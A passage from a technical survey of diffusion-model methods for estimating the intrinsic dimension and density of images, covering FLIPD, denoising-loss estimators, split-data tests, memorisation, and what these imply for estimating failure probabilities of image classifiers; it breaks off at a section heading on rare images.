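Diffusion models learn the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noisy images and points in the direction where that density rises fastest. They do not usually output the density itself. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) prove in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* that, close to the surface, the score points straight at the nearest point on it as the noise shrinks.

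They use this to count the perpendicular directions. They make 4 × D slightly noisy copies of an image, compute the score at each, and stack the results in a matrix. The matrix's singular values measure how far the score vectors extend in different directions. About D − d of them should be large and the other d nearly zero, so they look for the biggest drop between consecutive values.

In a 100-dimensional space, the method estimated 11 dimensions for a 10-dimensional sphere and 51 for a 50-dimensional one. For a curve that bends through all 100 dimensions, it estimated 1, while a method based on flat subspaces estimated 98. For a mixture of two spheres with 10 and 30 dimensions, it estimated 10 or 31, depending on the starting point.

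The method is slow for large images. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would need 602,112 noisy copies. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) report in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* that computing the score vectors for one image coded as 16,384 numbers took two and a half hours.

### FLIPD and its proof

Kamkari and colleagues found a way to get LIDL's slope from a single diffusion model. Gaussian noise spreads probability in the same way that heat spreads through a solid, so an equation from physics links the change in density with δ to its variation in space. In terms of the score s, their estimator, FLIPD, is

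$$\hat d(x)=D+\delta^2\left(\nabla\cdot s(x)+\lVert s(x)\rVert^2\right).$$

The divergence $\nabla\cdot s$ adds up how quickly the score changes in each direction. If the surface is flat and the density on it is even, the score in a perpendicular direction is $-x/\delta^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the surface in that direction. Each of the $D - d$ perpendicular directions contributes $-1/\delta^2$ to the divergence, and the directions along the surface contribute nothing. The score is zero on the surface, so the formula gives $D - (D - d) = d$.

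A random approximation of the divergence makes FLIPD fast. It took 0.2 seconds for the images coded as 16,384 numbers.

At first, Kamkari and colleagues could prove FLIPD correct only for flat surfaces. The theorem behind LIDL was not enough, because its bounded term could still vary with δ and distort the slope. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) proved that the slope converges to d − D on any smooth surface, provided the density is continuous and positive at x and does not extend too far from x along the surface. The proof also covers several surfaces of different dimensions if there is a gap between them.

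The gap condition excludes the connected shapes that Wang and Wang proposed for images, at least at the junctions where the dimension changes. The proof also assumes a perfectly learned score and noise that shrinks to zero. Because pixel values are rounded, in practice users must run FLIPD at a larger noise level, where the proof does not guarantee its accuracy.

### The denoising loss

Diffusion models learn by predicting the noise in a noisy image, and the denoising loss is the average squared error of that prediction. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025) shows that this loss is an estimate of the dimension.

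In a noisy photograph of the chair, noise perpendicular to the surface makes the image look unlike any clean photograph, so a good network can detect and remove it. Noise along the surface changes the chair's pose slightly. The network can't remove this noise because nothing in the image shows that the original pose was different. In units of the noise variance, the expected error is 1 for each of the six directions along the surface and 0 for each perpendicular direction, so the total is six.

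Real images also have some thickness around the surface. If their spread in each perpendicular direction has standard deviation τ, and the network is trained on noise of standard deviation δ, Yeats and colleagues prove that the average loss is at least

$$d+(D-d)\,\frac{\tau^2}{\delta^2+\tau^2}.$$

They obtain the same lower bound for the average FLIPD on noisy images. An imperfect network can only increase the average loss on new images, so the loss tends to overestimate the dimension.

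The second term can be large even for very thin data, because it is multiplied by the number of perpendicular directions. Tempczyk and colleagues suggest setting δ to at least ten times the standard deviation of the noise to be ignored. At ten times, the second term is about 8 for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, but about 1,490 for colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. To bring it below 1 for these photographs, δ would have to be 388 times the sensor noise. If the sensor noise is one brightness level, δ would exceed the range of 256 levels, and the picture would be unrecognisable.

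### Accuracy on data of known dimension

Kamkari and colleagues tested the methods on mixtures of flat and curved sets. Two of the methods, local PCA and ESS, are based on nearest neighbours, and ESS uses the angles between neighbours. The table gives the average error in the estimated dimension.

| Test set | FLIPD | LIDL | Normal bundle | ESS | Local PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30 and 90 dimensions in 100, flat | 1.3 | 8.5 | 61.6 | 21.9 | 20.1 |
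| 10, 25 and 50 dimensions in 100, curved | 3.9 | 18.6 | 74.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| 10, 80 and 200 dimensions in 800, flat | 14.3 | 120 | 715 | 1.4 | 0.01 |
| 900 dimensions in 1,000, flat | 12.8 | 24.9 | 100 | 14.5 | 219 |

FLIPD was the most accurate of the three methods that use generative models, and it ranked the points in each mixture correctly. On the 900-dimensional set, its error was 12.8, compared with 219 for local PCA. But ESS did almost as well on that set, and local PCA was nearly perfect on the mixture in 800 dimensions. The normal-bundle method had an error of 100 on the 900-dimensional set, the same as an estimate of 1,000 for every point would give. Kamkari and colleagues found that this method, with its recommended settings, consistently gave almost the full ambient dimension, unlike in the original tests on spheres.

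Yeats and colleagues used only 2,000 points per surface and compared a transformer, which processes the input in pieces and learns how they relate, with a fully connected network, which has no such structure. These average errors are for noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the two nearest-neighbour methods used 50 neighbours.

| Surface | Denoising loss, transformer | Denoising loss, fully connected | FLIPD, transformer | MLE | ESS |
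|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere, 16 dimensions in 64 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Twin peaks, 128 in 256 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 79.0 | 7.1 |
| Torus, 32 in 128 | 4.2 | 28.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 29.7 |
| Nonlinear surface, 32 in 128 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 12.9 | 11.7 | 1.3 |

On the 128-dimensional surface, the denoising loss was off by less than 5 and the MLE by 79. But on the torus, the MLE was more accurate. The denoising loss was off by 4 with a transformer, slightly worse than the MLE, and by 29 with a fully connected network, although the data and the formula were the same.

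The earlier diffusion-based methods do much worse on a newer benchmark. *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (Osada, 2026) tested them on a mixture of curved sets with 10, 80 and 200 dimensions in a space of 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. FLIPD's average error was 1,241, while answering 80 for every point would have given an average error of 63. On a 900-dimensional set in the same space, FLIPD was off by 8 when the set was flat and by 783 when it was curved.

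FLIPD's errors are so large because it adds up small mistakes over all the perpendicular directions. If the network underestimates the slope of the score by a tenth in each of 3,000 directions, FLIPD's estimate is 300 too high. Osada instead counts the directions in which the score hardly changes, so a modest mistake in a perpendicular direction does not affect the count. Osada's estimates were off by 5 on the curved mixture and by 19 on the curved 900-dimensional set.

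Counting should also work better on thick data. If δ is ten times the thickness, the slope in a perpendicular direction is only 1% smaller than it would be for perfectly thin data, so it is still easy to distinguish from zero. But the method still depends on a well-trained network, and Osada acknowledges that it is unclear how to check whether a network is well trained for real images.

### Why a finite sample can be enough

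These methods do not need close neighbours, but they are still limited by the information in the sample. The 2,000 points on the 128-dimensional surface are far apart compared with the noise that Yeats and colleagues added. A network that minimised the denoising loss perfectly on those points would map each noisy version back to the exact point it came from. Its loss, and therefore the estimated dimension, would be zero, which is correct for 2,000 isolated points but not for the surface.

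The estimate is close to 128 only because the network does not learn the training set perfectly. It fills the gaps between the training points, and does so accurately on this surface. The fully connected network's error of 29 on the 32-dimensional torus could mean that the network had largely memorised its training points, but an overestimate of the dimension could produce the same error.

Osada gives direct evidence that memorisation lowers the estimates. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 sometimes generates near-copies of its training photographs. When Osada compared these near-copies with other generated images of similar complexity, the near-copy had the lower estimated dimension in 99.9% of pairs. The method therefore measures the distribution the model learned, which may differ from the distribution of the photographs.

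Diffusion-based methods assume that the network correctly fills the gaps between data points, whereas nearest-neighbour methods rely on distant neighbours. The diffusion assumption may well be the better one for photographs, since these networks generate convincing new ones, but tests on tori and spheres cannot confirm this.

### Values for images

Kamkari and colleagues obtained an average dimension of about 130 for MNIST and about 170 for Fashion-MNIST. The nearest-neighbour method that Pope and colleagues preferred gave estimates between 7 and 13 for MNIST. If the density has two derivatives, halving the error in estimating it takes about 360 times as many images at d = 13 and $1.5\times10^{20}$ times as many at d = 130.

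The normal-bundle method gives similar values. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that it gave 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) used a closely related method on three image datasets and also found large differences between classes.

Kamkari and colleagues attribute the gap to nearest-neighbour methods underestimating high dimensions, but this can't be the whole explanation. By the approximation used earlier for spheres, the MLE would give about 60, not 13, for a 128-dimensional sphere with only 10,000 points. Handwritten digits probably vary a great deal in a few directions and slightly in many others. Nearest-neighbour methods largely miss the slight variation, as in Pope and colleagues' test with added noise.

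The values of 130 and 170 are uncertain too. They come from a fully connected network, which could generate reasonable digits but not good photographs. For photographs, Kamkari and colleagues switched to a U-Net, a network designed for images. With the U-Net, their automatic procedure for choosing the noise level no longer gave sensible dimensions, even for MNIST. They describe this dependence on the network type as a limitation but argue that the estimates are still useful for ranking images by complexity.

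One possible reason for the dependence is that a true score is always the gradient of some function, but a network's output need not be. Horvat and Pfister (2024), in *On gauge freedom, conservativity and intrinsic dimensionality estimation in diffusion models*, found that their method recovered the exact dimension of spheres when they forced the network's output to be a gradient. Without that constraint, the method could not find the two dimensions of a simple distribution in five-dimensional space, even with a larger network. Other methods have worked without the constraint, so it isn't always necessary.

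Kamkari and colleagues supported the rankings mainly by comparing their estimates with each image's PNG file size, which is larger for images with more detail. Across four datasets, the rank correlation with file size was between 0.82 and 0.88 for FLIPD, but at most 0.44 for local PCA and ESS. The high correlation shows that FLIPD responds to visual detail, but doesn't show that FLIPD's values are correct.

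Calculating the number of images needed requires the dimension itself, not just a ranking, because the dimension appears in the exponent. An assessor could still use a ranking to find where an operational profile will be hardest to estimate. Tempczyk and colleagues found that classifiers tend to be less accurate on images with a higher estimated dimension, so the parts of the profile that are hardest to estimate may also contain a large share of the failures.

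### The dimension depends on the scale

Kamkari and colleagues use a string inside a doughnut to show how the noise level affects the estimate. The doughnut is a hollow tube with a radius of 1, bent into a ring with a radius of 10, and the string runs around the middle of the tube. With little noise, FLIPD gives 2 for points on the tube's surface and 1 for points on the string. With much more noise, it gives 1 for both, which is also right for the tube at that larger scale, because from far away the tube looks like a thin ring.

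Kamkari and colleagues choose a noise level by plotting the estimated dimension against the noise and looking for a bend where the curve levels off. For the tube, the curve bends near 2 and again near 1, so even this simple shape has two reasonable estimates of its dimension.

Measurement errors can make the dimension change more than once as the scale increases. Tempczyk and colleagues describe a particle moving along a curve in a plane, with its position measured imprecisely and then rounded. At the scale of the rounding, the data consist of isolated points and have dimension zero. At the scale of the measurement error they form a two-dimensional cloud, and at larger scales a one-dimensional curve. Sensor noise and rounding affect photographs in the same way.

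When the variation has no clear gap between large and small, no noise level is obviously right. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_i$ in the ith direction. At its centre, LIDL with exact densities gives

$$\hat d=\sum_i\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+\delta^2}.$$

A direction with a spread much larger than δ adds 1 to the estimated dimension, and one with a much smaller spread adds almost 0. If the spreads decrease gradually from one direction to the next, the estimate falls smoothly as δ grows and never levels off.

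The noise scale also filters out variation according to pixel contrast rather than importance. When Tempczyk and colleagues used noise above a tenth of the brightness range on Fashion-MNIST, a group of dark clothes appeared to have dimension zero. Dark images differ only slightly in pixel value, but a classifier used at night may depend on those differences.

### The effective dimensionality of photographs

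Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, report the dimension at every noise level instead of choosing one scale. They trained a network on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 grey pixels, so D is 4,096. The network outputs the log density of a noisy image directly, unlike an ordinary diffusion model, and the score is the gradient of that output.

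For a clean image x and a noisy version y with noise variance t, they define the effective dimensionality as

$$d_{\text{eff}}(x,t)=\frac1t\,\mathbb{E}_y\!\left[\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]\rVert^2\,\middle|\,x\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]$ is the best possible reconstruction of the clean image. The formula gives the average squared error of the reconstruction divided by the noise variance, which is the denoising loss of an ideal network. Guth and colleagues prove that this loss also equals D minus the rate at which the expected negative log density rises with $\tfrac12\log t$. The denoising loss and the slope used by LIDL therefore measure the same thing, except that LIDL and FLIPD evaluate the density at the clean image instead of averaging over noisy versions.

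At the same noise level, some photographs had only a few effective dimensions and others had nearly all 4,096. The dimensions spanned almost this whole range at every noise variance from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-2}$, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. Photographs with few dimensions tended to show a small object against a plain, often white background, while those with the most tended to have dense texture throughout.

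Other diffusion-based measurements of dimension are also very high at low noise. Yeats and colleagues studied cat pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, working in its 16,384-dimensional latent space. The pictures seemed to occupy most of those dimensions at the lowest noise levels and looked like a single point at the highest.

### Rounding, noise and texture

Part of the noise range that Guth and colleagues report lies below the resolution of the images. The images have 256 brightness levels, so Guth and colleagues put the limit at a noise variance of about $10^{-5}$, a standard deviation of just under one level. Below that limit, the data are isolated points and the result depends on how the network fills the space between them. The network gives every possible image some probability, so its effective dimensionality must reach 4,096 once the noise is small enough, whatever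 the photographs are like. The meaningful range of noise therefore runs from a standard deviation of about one brightness level to about 26.

Sensor noise can't explain the values at the upper end of this range. According to the thickness formula, sensor noise of one level would contribute about six dimensions, not thousands, when the added noise is 26 levels. Reducing the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels also averages away some of the sensor noise.

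An imperfect network could explain part of the result. If it removes noise from gravel or foliage less well than an ideal network, the remaining error counts as extra dimensions. The network removes noise about as well as an ordinary diffusion model, but nobody knows how far either is from the ideal.

A surface of low dimension can also look high-dimensional if it is folded tightly enough. A long thread packed into a box is one-dimensional up close but looks three-dimensional at scales larger than the gaps between its strands. Photographs of gravel might similarly lie on a tightly folded surface with few dimensions, since moving the camera slightly changes nearly every pixel. The low dimension would then be visible only at scales so small that rounding has already destroyed the detail.

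The measurements are hard to reconcile with the simple form of the manifold hypothesis, in which all photographs lie close to one smooth surface of a single small dimension. They are compatible with other forms of the hypothesis, in which the dimension varies from image to image or the surface is tightly folded. Guth and colleagues likewise say that their results challenge simple interpretations of the hypothesis.

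Estimating a distribution on a tightly folded surface is hardly easier than on a high-dimensional one, because the folded surface's small reach greatly increases the number of images required. If an operational profile contains textured scenes with 4,000 effective dimensions and the density has two derivatives, halving the worst-case error would multiply the number of images needed by a 603-digit number.

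Guth and colleagues conclude that the dimensions they measured are too high to explain how networks avoid the curse of dimensionality. Yet two of their networks, trained on separate sets of 100,000 photographs, assigned nearly the same probabilities to the same images. The researchers therefore suspect that the probability density of photographs has some other regularity that nobody has yet described.

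## Do generative models recover the density of images from finite data?

Guth and colleagues' two networks may agree because both have learned the true density. If so, the worst-case rates are far too pessimistic for photographs, and an assessor might be able to take an operational profile from a trained model. This is hard to check because nobody knows the true density of photographs.

### The split-data test

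To check models without knowing the true density, researchers divide a dataset into two parts with no images in common, train a model on each, and compare the models. If the models depend heavily on which images they were trained on, they will differ.

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues ran this test on small pictures of celebrity faces, with duplicates removed. They trained pairs of U-Nets on 1 to 100,000 faces each and had both networks in each pair generate pictures from the same starting noise. With up to 100 training faces, each network reproduced faces from its own set. With 1,000, the results resembled training faces but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble any in their training sets.

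This is stronger evidence than equal average errors on training and test images, because two networks can have the same average error and still make different mistakes. But similar pictures don't show that the two networks assign the same probabilities. To compare the probabilities, Guth and colleagues needed a network that outputs the density.

### Dual score matching

An ordinary diffusion model learns the gradient of the log-density, which in principle determines the density up to a constant factor, but it can learn the gradient only where there are data. Guth and colleagues show this with an equal mixture of two normal distributions in 1,000 dimensions, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. Almost all points from the first lie about 32 units from the centre, and almost all from the second about 126. A network trained only on the gradient learned it well at both distances, but with no data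 in between, it could not learn the ratio of the densities at the two distances.

Adding enough noise merges the two groups, which fills the gap between them. A network that learns how the density changes with both the image and the noise level can therefore be used to compare the density in the two groups. The comparison follows a path that raises the noise until the groups merge, crosses from one to the other, and lowers the noise again.

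The network outputs U(y,t), the negative log density of a noisy image y at noise variance t. If x is the clean image and D the number of pixel values, the two derivatives of the true U are

$$\nabla_y U=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{y-x}{t}\,\middle|\,y\right],\qquad \frac{\partial U}{\partial t}=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{D}{2t}-\frac{\lVert y-x\rVert^2}{2t^2}\,\middle|\,y\right].$$

The first is the usual denoising target. The second compares the squared distance between the noisy and clean images with its average value, Dt. If y is closer to the likely clean images than is usual for noise of this size, it lies where probability is concentrated, and more noise will lower the density there.

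Nobody can calculate these averages for photographs, but training doesn't require them. The conditional average is the prediction with the smallest squared error, so it is enough to compare the network's derivatives with the quantities in brackets for many pairs of clean and noisy images. Dual score matching minimises the two errors together.

Matching derivatives leaves one constant undetermined. At very high noise the distribution is almost exactly normal, with a known average log density, so Guth and colleagues choose the constant to match this average. The resulting density is only approximately normalised, and they have no proof that a small training error guarantees an accurate density. Training took 120 hours on one processor, compared with 32 for an ordinary diffusion network. But the trained network computes the densities of 50,000 images in 12 seconds, while the ordinary network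 takes over three hours. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to correlated noise, so that a single network can also give the density of possible originals for a blurred or partly hidden photograph.

For the split-data test, Guth and colleagues trained each network on 10 to 100,000 colour photographs from ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. With small training sets, the two networks assigned very different densities to the same photograph. The estimates gradually converged as the sets grew and were nearly equal at 100,000 photographs. Estimates for the photographs with the highest densities took the most data to converge, perhaps because these photographs lie in thin regions, where a small error in position changes the density greatly.

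Guth and colleagues put the remaining disagreement at about 0.1 decibels per dimension, where ten decibels are a factor of ten. Over 4,096 pixel values, that adds up to a factor of about $10^{41}$, which is small only compared with the enormous range of densities.

### Agreement without accuracy

Statisticians divide an estimator's error into variance, which comes from the particular sample drawn, and bias, which remains after averaging over all possible samples. The split-data test measures variance. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalization as near-zero variance, regardless of bias. Guth and colleagues acknowledge that their networks could agree with each other and still be wrong.

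Diffusion models trained on separate data can agree with each other and still be wrong if their networks are restricted. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (Levine and Weiss, 2026) proves that a diffusion model with a linear denoiser always generates samples from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of its training images. Two such models trained on large separate sets of faces would agree almost perfectly, because the sets have almost the same mean and covariance. Both would be wrong, because faces do not follow a normal distribution.

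The agreement between real networks may partly have the same cause. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained a U-Net and a transformer on each of two separate sets of 30,000 faces. All four networks generated similar faces from the same noise, and so did a linear formula that used only the mean and covariance of the images. When the researchers divided the images so that the two sets had different means or variances, the networks agreed much less.

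Wang and colleagues also found that, with 3,000 training faces, U-Nets no longer copied their training images but generated faces that were too similar to the average face, with smooth textures and backgrounds. Linear theory predicts this bias, because a denoiser trained on too few images removes subtle variation as if it were noise. The split-data test would miss it, because two networks trained on different sets of 3,000 faces would share it. The bias disappeared at about 30,000 faces.

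Guth and colleagues' two networks also share an architecture and any bias that comes with it. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) compares seven diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, including U-Nets and transformers, and finds that they generate similar images from the same noise. The agreement is therefore less likely to depend on one architecture, but all seven models learned from the same dataset and could still share a bias.

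When data is scarce, what a network learns depends heavily on its architecture as well as the data. Levine and Weiss trained variants of a U-Net on the same 1,000 faces. The standard version, with three pooling layers, generated new and fairly realistic faces. Adding a fourth pooling layer, which lets each output pixel depend on more of the image, made the network mostly copy its training faces. Using only two distorted the results, and using fewer channels made the faces blurry. These differences may shrink as the training set grows.

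### Test likelihood

A biased model should assign lower densities to new photographs than the true distribution does. Researchers measure this with the average negative log likelihood on test images, expressed in bits per pixel value. The expected score equals the entropy of the true distribution plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the model's error, so lower scores are better.

Guth and colleagues' network scored 3.36 on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, while the other models they list scored between 2.99 and 3.81. They warn that differences in preparing the images and computing the score can change the result by 0.5 or more, so these scores don't reliably rank the models. The entropy of photographs is unknown, so nobody can tell how much of the 3.36 is error, though Guth and colleagues take the low score as a sign of small bias.

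A reliability assessor would need a far smaller error than such scores can show. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence, measured in natural-logarithm units. To guarantee with this bound that a failure probability λ is within 0.01 of the true value, the divergence must be at most 0.0002 units per image. For a colour photograph of this size, with 12,288 pixel values, that is about $2\times10^{-8}$ bits per value, but published scores have only two decimal places. A model could give an accurate λ without meeting this condition, but its likelihood score would not be enough to show that λ was accurate.

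### Density and frequency

Guth and colleagues also computed the densities of 50,000 test images, using the same greyscale network they had used to measure dimension. The highest density was about $10^{14{,}000}$ times the lowest. Density was high for the plain photographs with few dimensions and low for the textured ones with many. Changing an image's brightness had little effect on its density, but raising the contrast lowered it.

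The probability of a kind of image is its density multiplied by the volume it occupies. Textured photographs have such low density compared with plain ones that they would never appear in a dataset if density alone determined frequency. They do appear because there are vastly more possible textured images, and this difference in volume almost cancels the difference in density.

Suppose a robot sees gravel in 99% of its images and a blank wall in the other 1%. Each kind of image is spread evenly over its own region of a 4,096-dimensional pixel space, and the wall region is half as wide as the gravel region in every direction. Its volume is therefore smaller by a factor of $2^{4096}$, so a wall image has about $10^{1231}$ times the density of a gravel image, although the robot sees gravel 99 times as often.

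If images of one kind occur with frequency $f$ and fill a region of width $r$, their negative log density is roughly $D\log r-\log f$, where $D$ is the number of pixel values. Because $D$ is so large, the first term is much larger than the second. Guth and colleagues estimate that recovering $f$ to within 10% would require log densities with errors about 500 times smaller than the disagreement between their two networks. It is much easier to estimate $f$ by counting how often such images occur in a sample.

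In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that generative models trained on the photographs in CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers from SVHN, a dataset not used in training, than to CIFAR-10 images. Guth and colleagues attribute such results to the same effect of volume. If the density in some region is $10^{100}$ times higher than among the training images, but the region's volume is $10^{200}$ times smaller, the model will practically never generate an image from it.

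A related explanation is that adding a little noise to the data leaves a higher density near surfaces of lower intrinsic dimension. If two surfaces carry equal probability and the noise is 0.01 of their width, the density is about $10^{20}$ times as high near the one with ten fewer dimensions. Simple images unlike the training data can therefore have a high density even if the model gives them very little total probability, and a safety monitor that rejects only low-density images could let them through. Guth and colleagues also warn that their training does not control the density far from the data.

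### Independence between distant pixels

Guth and colleagues measured dimensions that are too high to explain why 100,000 photographs were enough for their networks to nearly agree. They roughly estimate that greyscale pictures of 64 by 64 pixels could show about $10^{5{,}180}$ different ImageNet-like scenes.

Independence could make the density easier to estimate, as it does for the chair's pose coordinates. Suppose every photograph consisted of 100 patches that varied independently, each with ten dimensions. The photographs would have 1,000 dimensions, but one would only need to estimate ten-dimensional densities. If all the patches followed the same distribution, each photograph would also provide 100 samples from it.

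Photographs of gravel may be a little like this. The split-data test offers some support, since the densities of textured photographs converged before those of plain ones, even though textured photographs have the most dimensions. If dimension alone determined how much data a network needs, we would expect the densities of plain photographs to converge first.

Neighbouring patches of a real photograph depend on each other, but distant patches may be nearly independent given the pixels between them. A Markov random field represents this with a graph that joins nearby pixels. If removing a group of pixels splits the graph in two, the two parts are independent given that group. The density is then a product of functions, one for each clique (a set of pixels that are all joined to one another).

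*Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* proves that, if the graph is known and the density has a bounded slope, the total variation error can fall at a rate of nearly $n^{-1/(2+r)}$, where r is the number of pixels in the largest clique. It also proves a rate of about $n^{-1/(4+r)}$ for a neural network. These bounds therefore also apply to the error in λ. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality in structured density estimation* (2024) makes the same kind of assumption without requiring low dimension, and *Nonparametric estimation of a factorizable density using diffusion models* (2025) applies this kind of assumption to diffusion models.

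For greyscale CIFAR-10 images, *Dimension-independent rates* connects pixels up to two steps apart, including diagonal steps. The largest clique is then a 3 by 3 block of pixels, so r is 9 instead of 1,024. At the better of the two rates, halving the error requires 2,048 times as many images, but without this structure that factor would be a 309-digit number.

The evidence for such small cliques is weak. In 100 random CIFAR-10 images, the brightness of one pixel was strongly correlated with that of a pixel four columns away. The correlation almost vanished among images that all had about the same brightness at a pixel next to the first. But uncorrelated pixels can still depend on each other, and some distant parts of photographs do. For example, both eyes in a face usually have the same colour, and the shadows in a street fall in the same direction.

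The cliques also have to grow with the resolution. For a photograph of 640 by 427 pixels, the paper suggests joining pixels up to six steps apart, so r is 49. Halving the error would then take about $2\times10^{15}$ times as many images. The Markov assumption may help explain why small images are learnable, but it doesn't make the worst-case guarantee practical for large photographs.

### Local patches and coarse structure

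Diffusion models may use similar local structure without anyone specifying a graph. A convolutional network computes each output pixel from a limited neighbourhood and applies the same rule everywhere. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) derives the best possible denoiser under these two restrictions. This denoiser needs no training because a formula gives its output directly from the training images.

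Without the restrictions, the best denoiser pulls the whole noisy image towards one training image and eventually copies it. The restricted denoiser pulls each part of the noisy image towards training patches that resemble that part, and these patches can come from different training images. The result is a mosaic whose neighbouring pieces fit together. Even a modest dataset allows a huge number of mosaics, since 100,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels contain 360 million overlapping 5 by 5 patches.

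Kamb and Ganguli calibrated the neighbourhood size at each noise level and could then predict individual outputs of trained convolutional networks. The median r², the share of variation their formula explained, was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best architecture on each of four datasets. It was 0.77 on CIFAR-10 for a network with attention layers, which combine information from distant parts of the image.

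Their theory also explains why generated images commonly show people with the wrong number of limbs. Late in generation, the network uses only small neighbourhoods of the image, so it can add a plausible arm in each of two distant places. Locality can therefore make a model both stable across training sets and biased, because a density built from local patches gives too much probability to people with three arms.

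Networks may become local without a convolutional design. According to Mirafzali and Marinescu, a linear filter based on the covariance of the data predicts the outputs of trained networks better than recent formulas built on the optimal denoiser. Adding this filter's locality to Kamb and Ganguli's formula gives the most accurate predictions so far. But locality cannot be the whole explanation, because *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) finds that small neighbourhoods are enough at most noise levels, but that any local denoiser must fail in a narrow range of them.

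A model could handle the long-range dependence by working at several scales. Any image density equals the density of a coarse version multiplied by the density of the detail given that version. A 4-by-4-pixel thumbnail has only 16 values but can show which side of a street is in shadow. If each added detail depends only on the thumbnail and a few nearby values, every factor in the product has low dimension, even though the whole photograph does not. Kamb and Ganguli find that trained networks generate pictures from coarse to fine. This fits the explanation, but doesn't show that the dependence at each scale is simple enough to account for convergence at 100,000 images.

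### A bias towards edges and smooth regions

Kadkhodaie and colleagues looked for the explanation in the networks themselves. For a given noisy image, their denoisers act like a set of filters, preserving some patterns and shrinking others. The preserved patterns oscillate along the image's contours and across its smooth regions. Many photographs consist largely of smooth regions with edges between them, so a network biased toward such patterns has much less to learn from data.

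To test whether this preference helps or harms, they made artificial images for which theory gives the approximately best denoiser. On images of smooth regions separated by smooth contours, the networks were nearly optimal. On images that lay on a low-dimensional manifold, the networks removed most of the noise perpendicular to the manifold, but kept some noise in additional oscillating patterns that the best denoiser would have removed.

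The networks are therefore biased on the kind of data that the strict manifold hypothesis describes, and this bias may inflate dimension estimates made with them.

### Memorization and generalization

A diffusion model that fits its training set perfectly generates only copies of its training images, so a useful model must fit them imperfectly. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) groups the explanations for this imperfect fit into limited network size, the training process and the architecture.

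In *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) calculate the training loss of a model that memorises and of one that generalises, and use these to predict the network size at which memorising starts to give the lower loss. In their experiments on artificial data, trained networks began to memorise at about the predicted size.

But large networks can generalise too, if training stops early enough. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) shows that networks large enough to memorise their training data generalise first. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) finds the same order, and also that wider networks memorise much sooner. A network of width 4,096 had memorised over 95% of its data after 4,000 passes through the training set, while one of width 256 had memorised barely 10% after 100,000.

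Marion and Wu cite two earlier studies which found that the number of training steps before memorization begins grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. With large datasets, training normally ends long before that point. They therefore consider it largely settled why large models don't memorize, and argue that researchers should now ask what the models learn before they start to memorize.

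Generative models may learn only part of the structure in their data. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* also trained diffusion models on artificial data with a hierarchy of rules that combine small parts into larger ones. With training sets of moderate size, the models learned only the lowest levels of the hierarchy before they began to memorise. Such a model produces new examples with correct details but incorrect overall structure.

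Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, measured the transition on ImageNet. They trained U-Nets of four sizes on 10 to 100,000 images, with four independently drawn training sets for each combination of network size and dataset size. They then estimated model information, which is how much a generated image reveals about which of the trained networks produced it.

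Model information stayed high while the networks copied their training images, then dropped as the training set grew by more than a factor of ten. Beyond that range, the part of it that depends on the training images fell in inverse proportion to the number of training images. Just after copying stopped, the generated images were new but blurred, and the Fréchet Inception Distance got worse before it improved again. Pai and colleagues used the results for smaller networks to predict those for a larger one trained on 250,000 images. Their predictions were within 7% for model information and 15% for the Fréchet distance.

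Pai and colleagues also prove a result that bears directly on λ. Each trained model assigns some probability to any fixed region of pixel space, such as the images that a classifier gets wrong. On average, this probability differs from its mean over all models by at most $\sqrt{I/2}$, where I is the model information in natural-logarithm units. If I falls as 1/n, halving this bound takes four times as many images, whatever the dimension.

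The total number of images needed can still be very large. Pai and colleagues derive their formula from a simplified case in which the data follow a normal distribution with equal variance in D directions and the model has to learn only the covariance. In that case, I is about $D^2/(4n)$ for large samples. With D = 4,096, bringing the limit down to 0.01 takes 21 billion images. The limit covers only variance between models, so even if all the models gave the failure region nearly the same probability, that probability could be wrong.

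Standard measures of image quality can fail to detect the transition from generating new images to copying training images. Marion and Wu trained U-Nets on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10 and measured the distance from the generated images to both the training set and a test set. The two distances stayed almost equal even as the networks began copying. Both sets are random samples from the same distribution, so copies of the training images match the test set about as well as they match the training set.

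### Rare images

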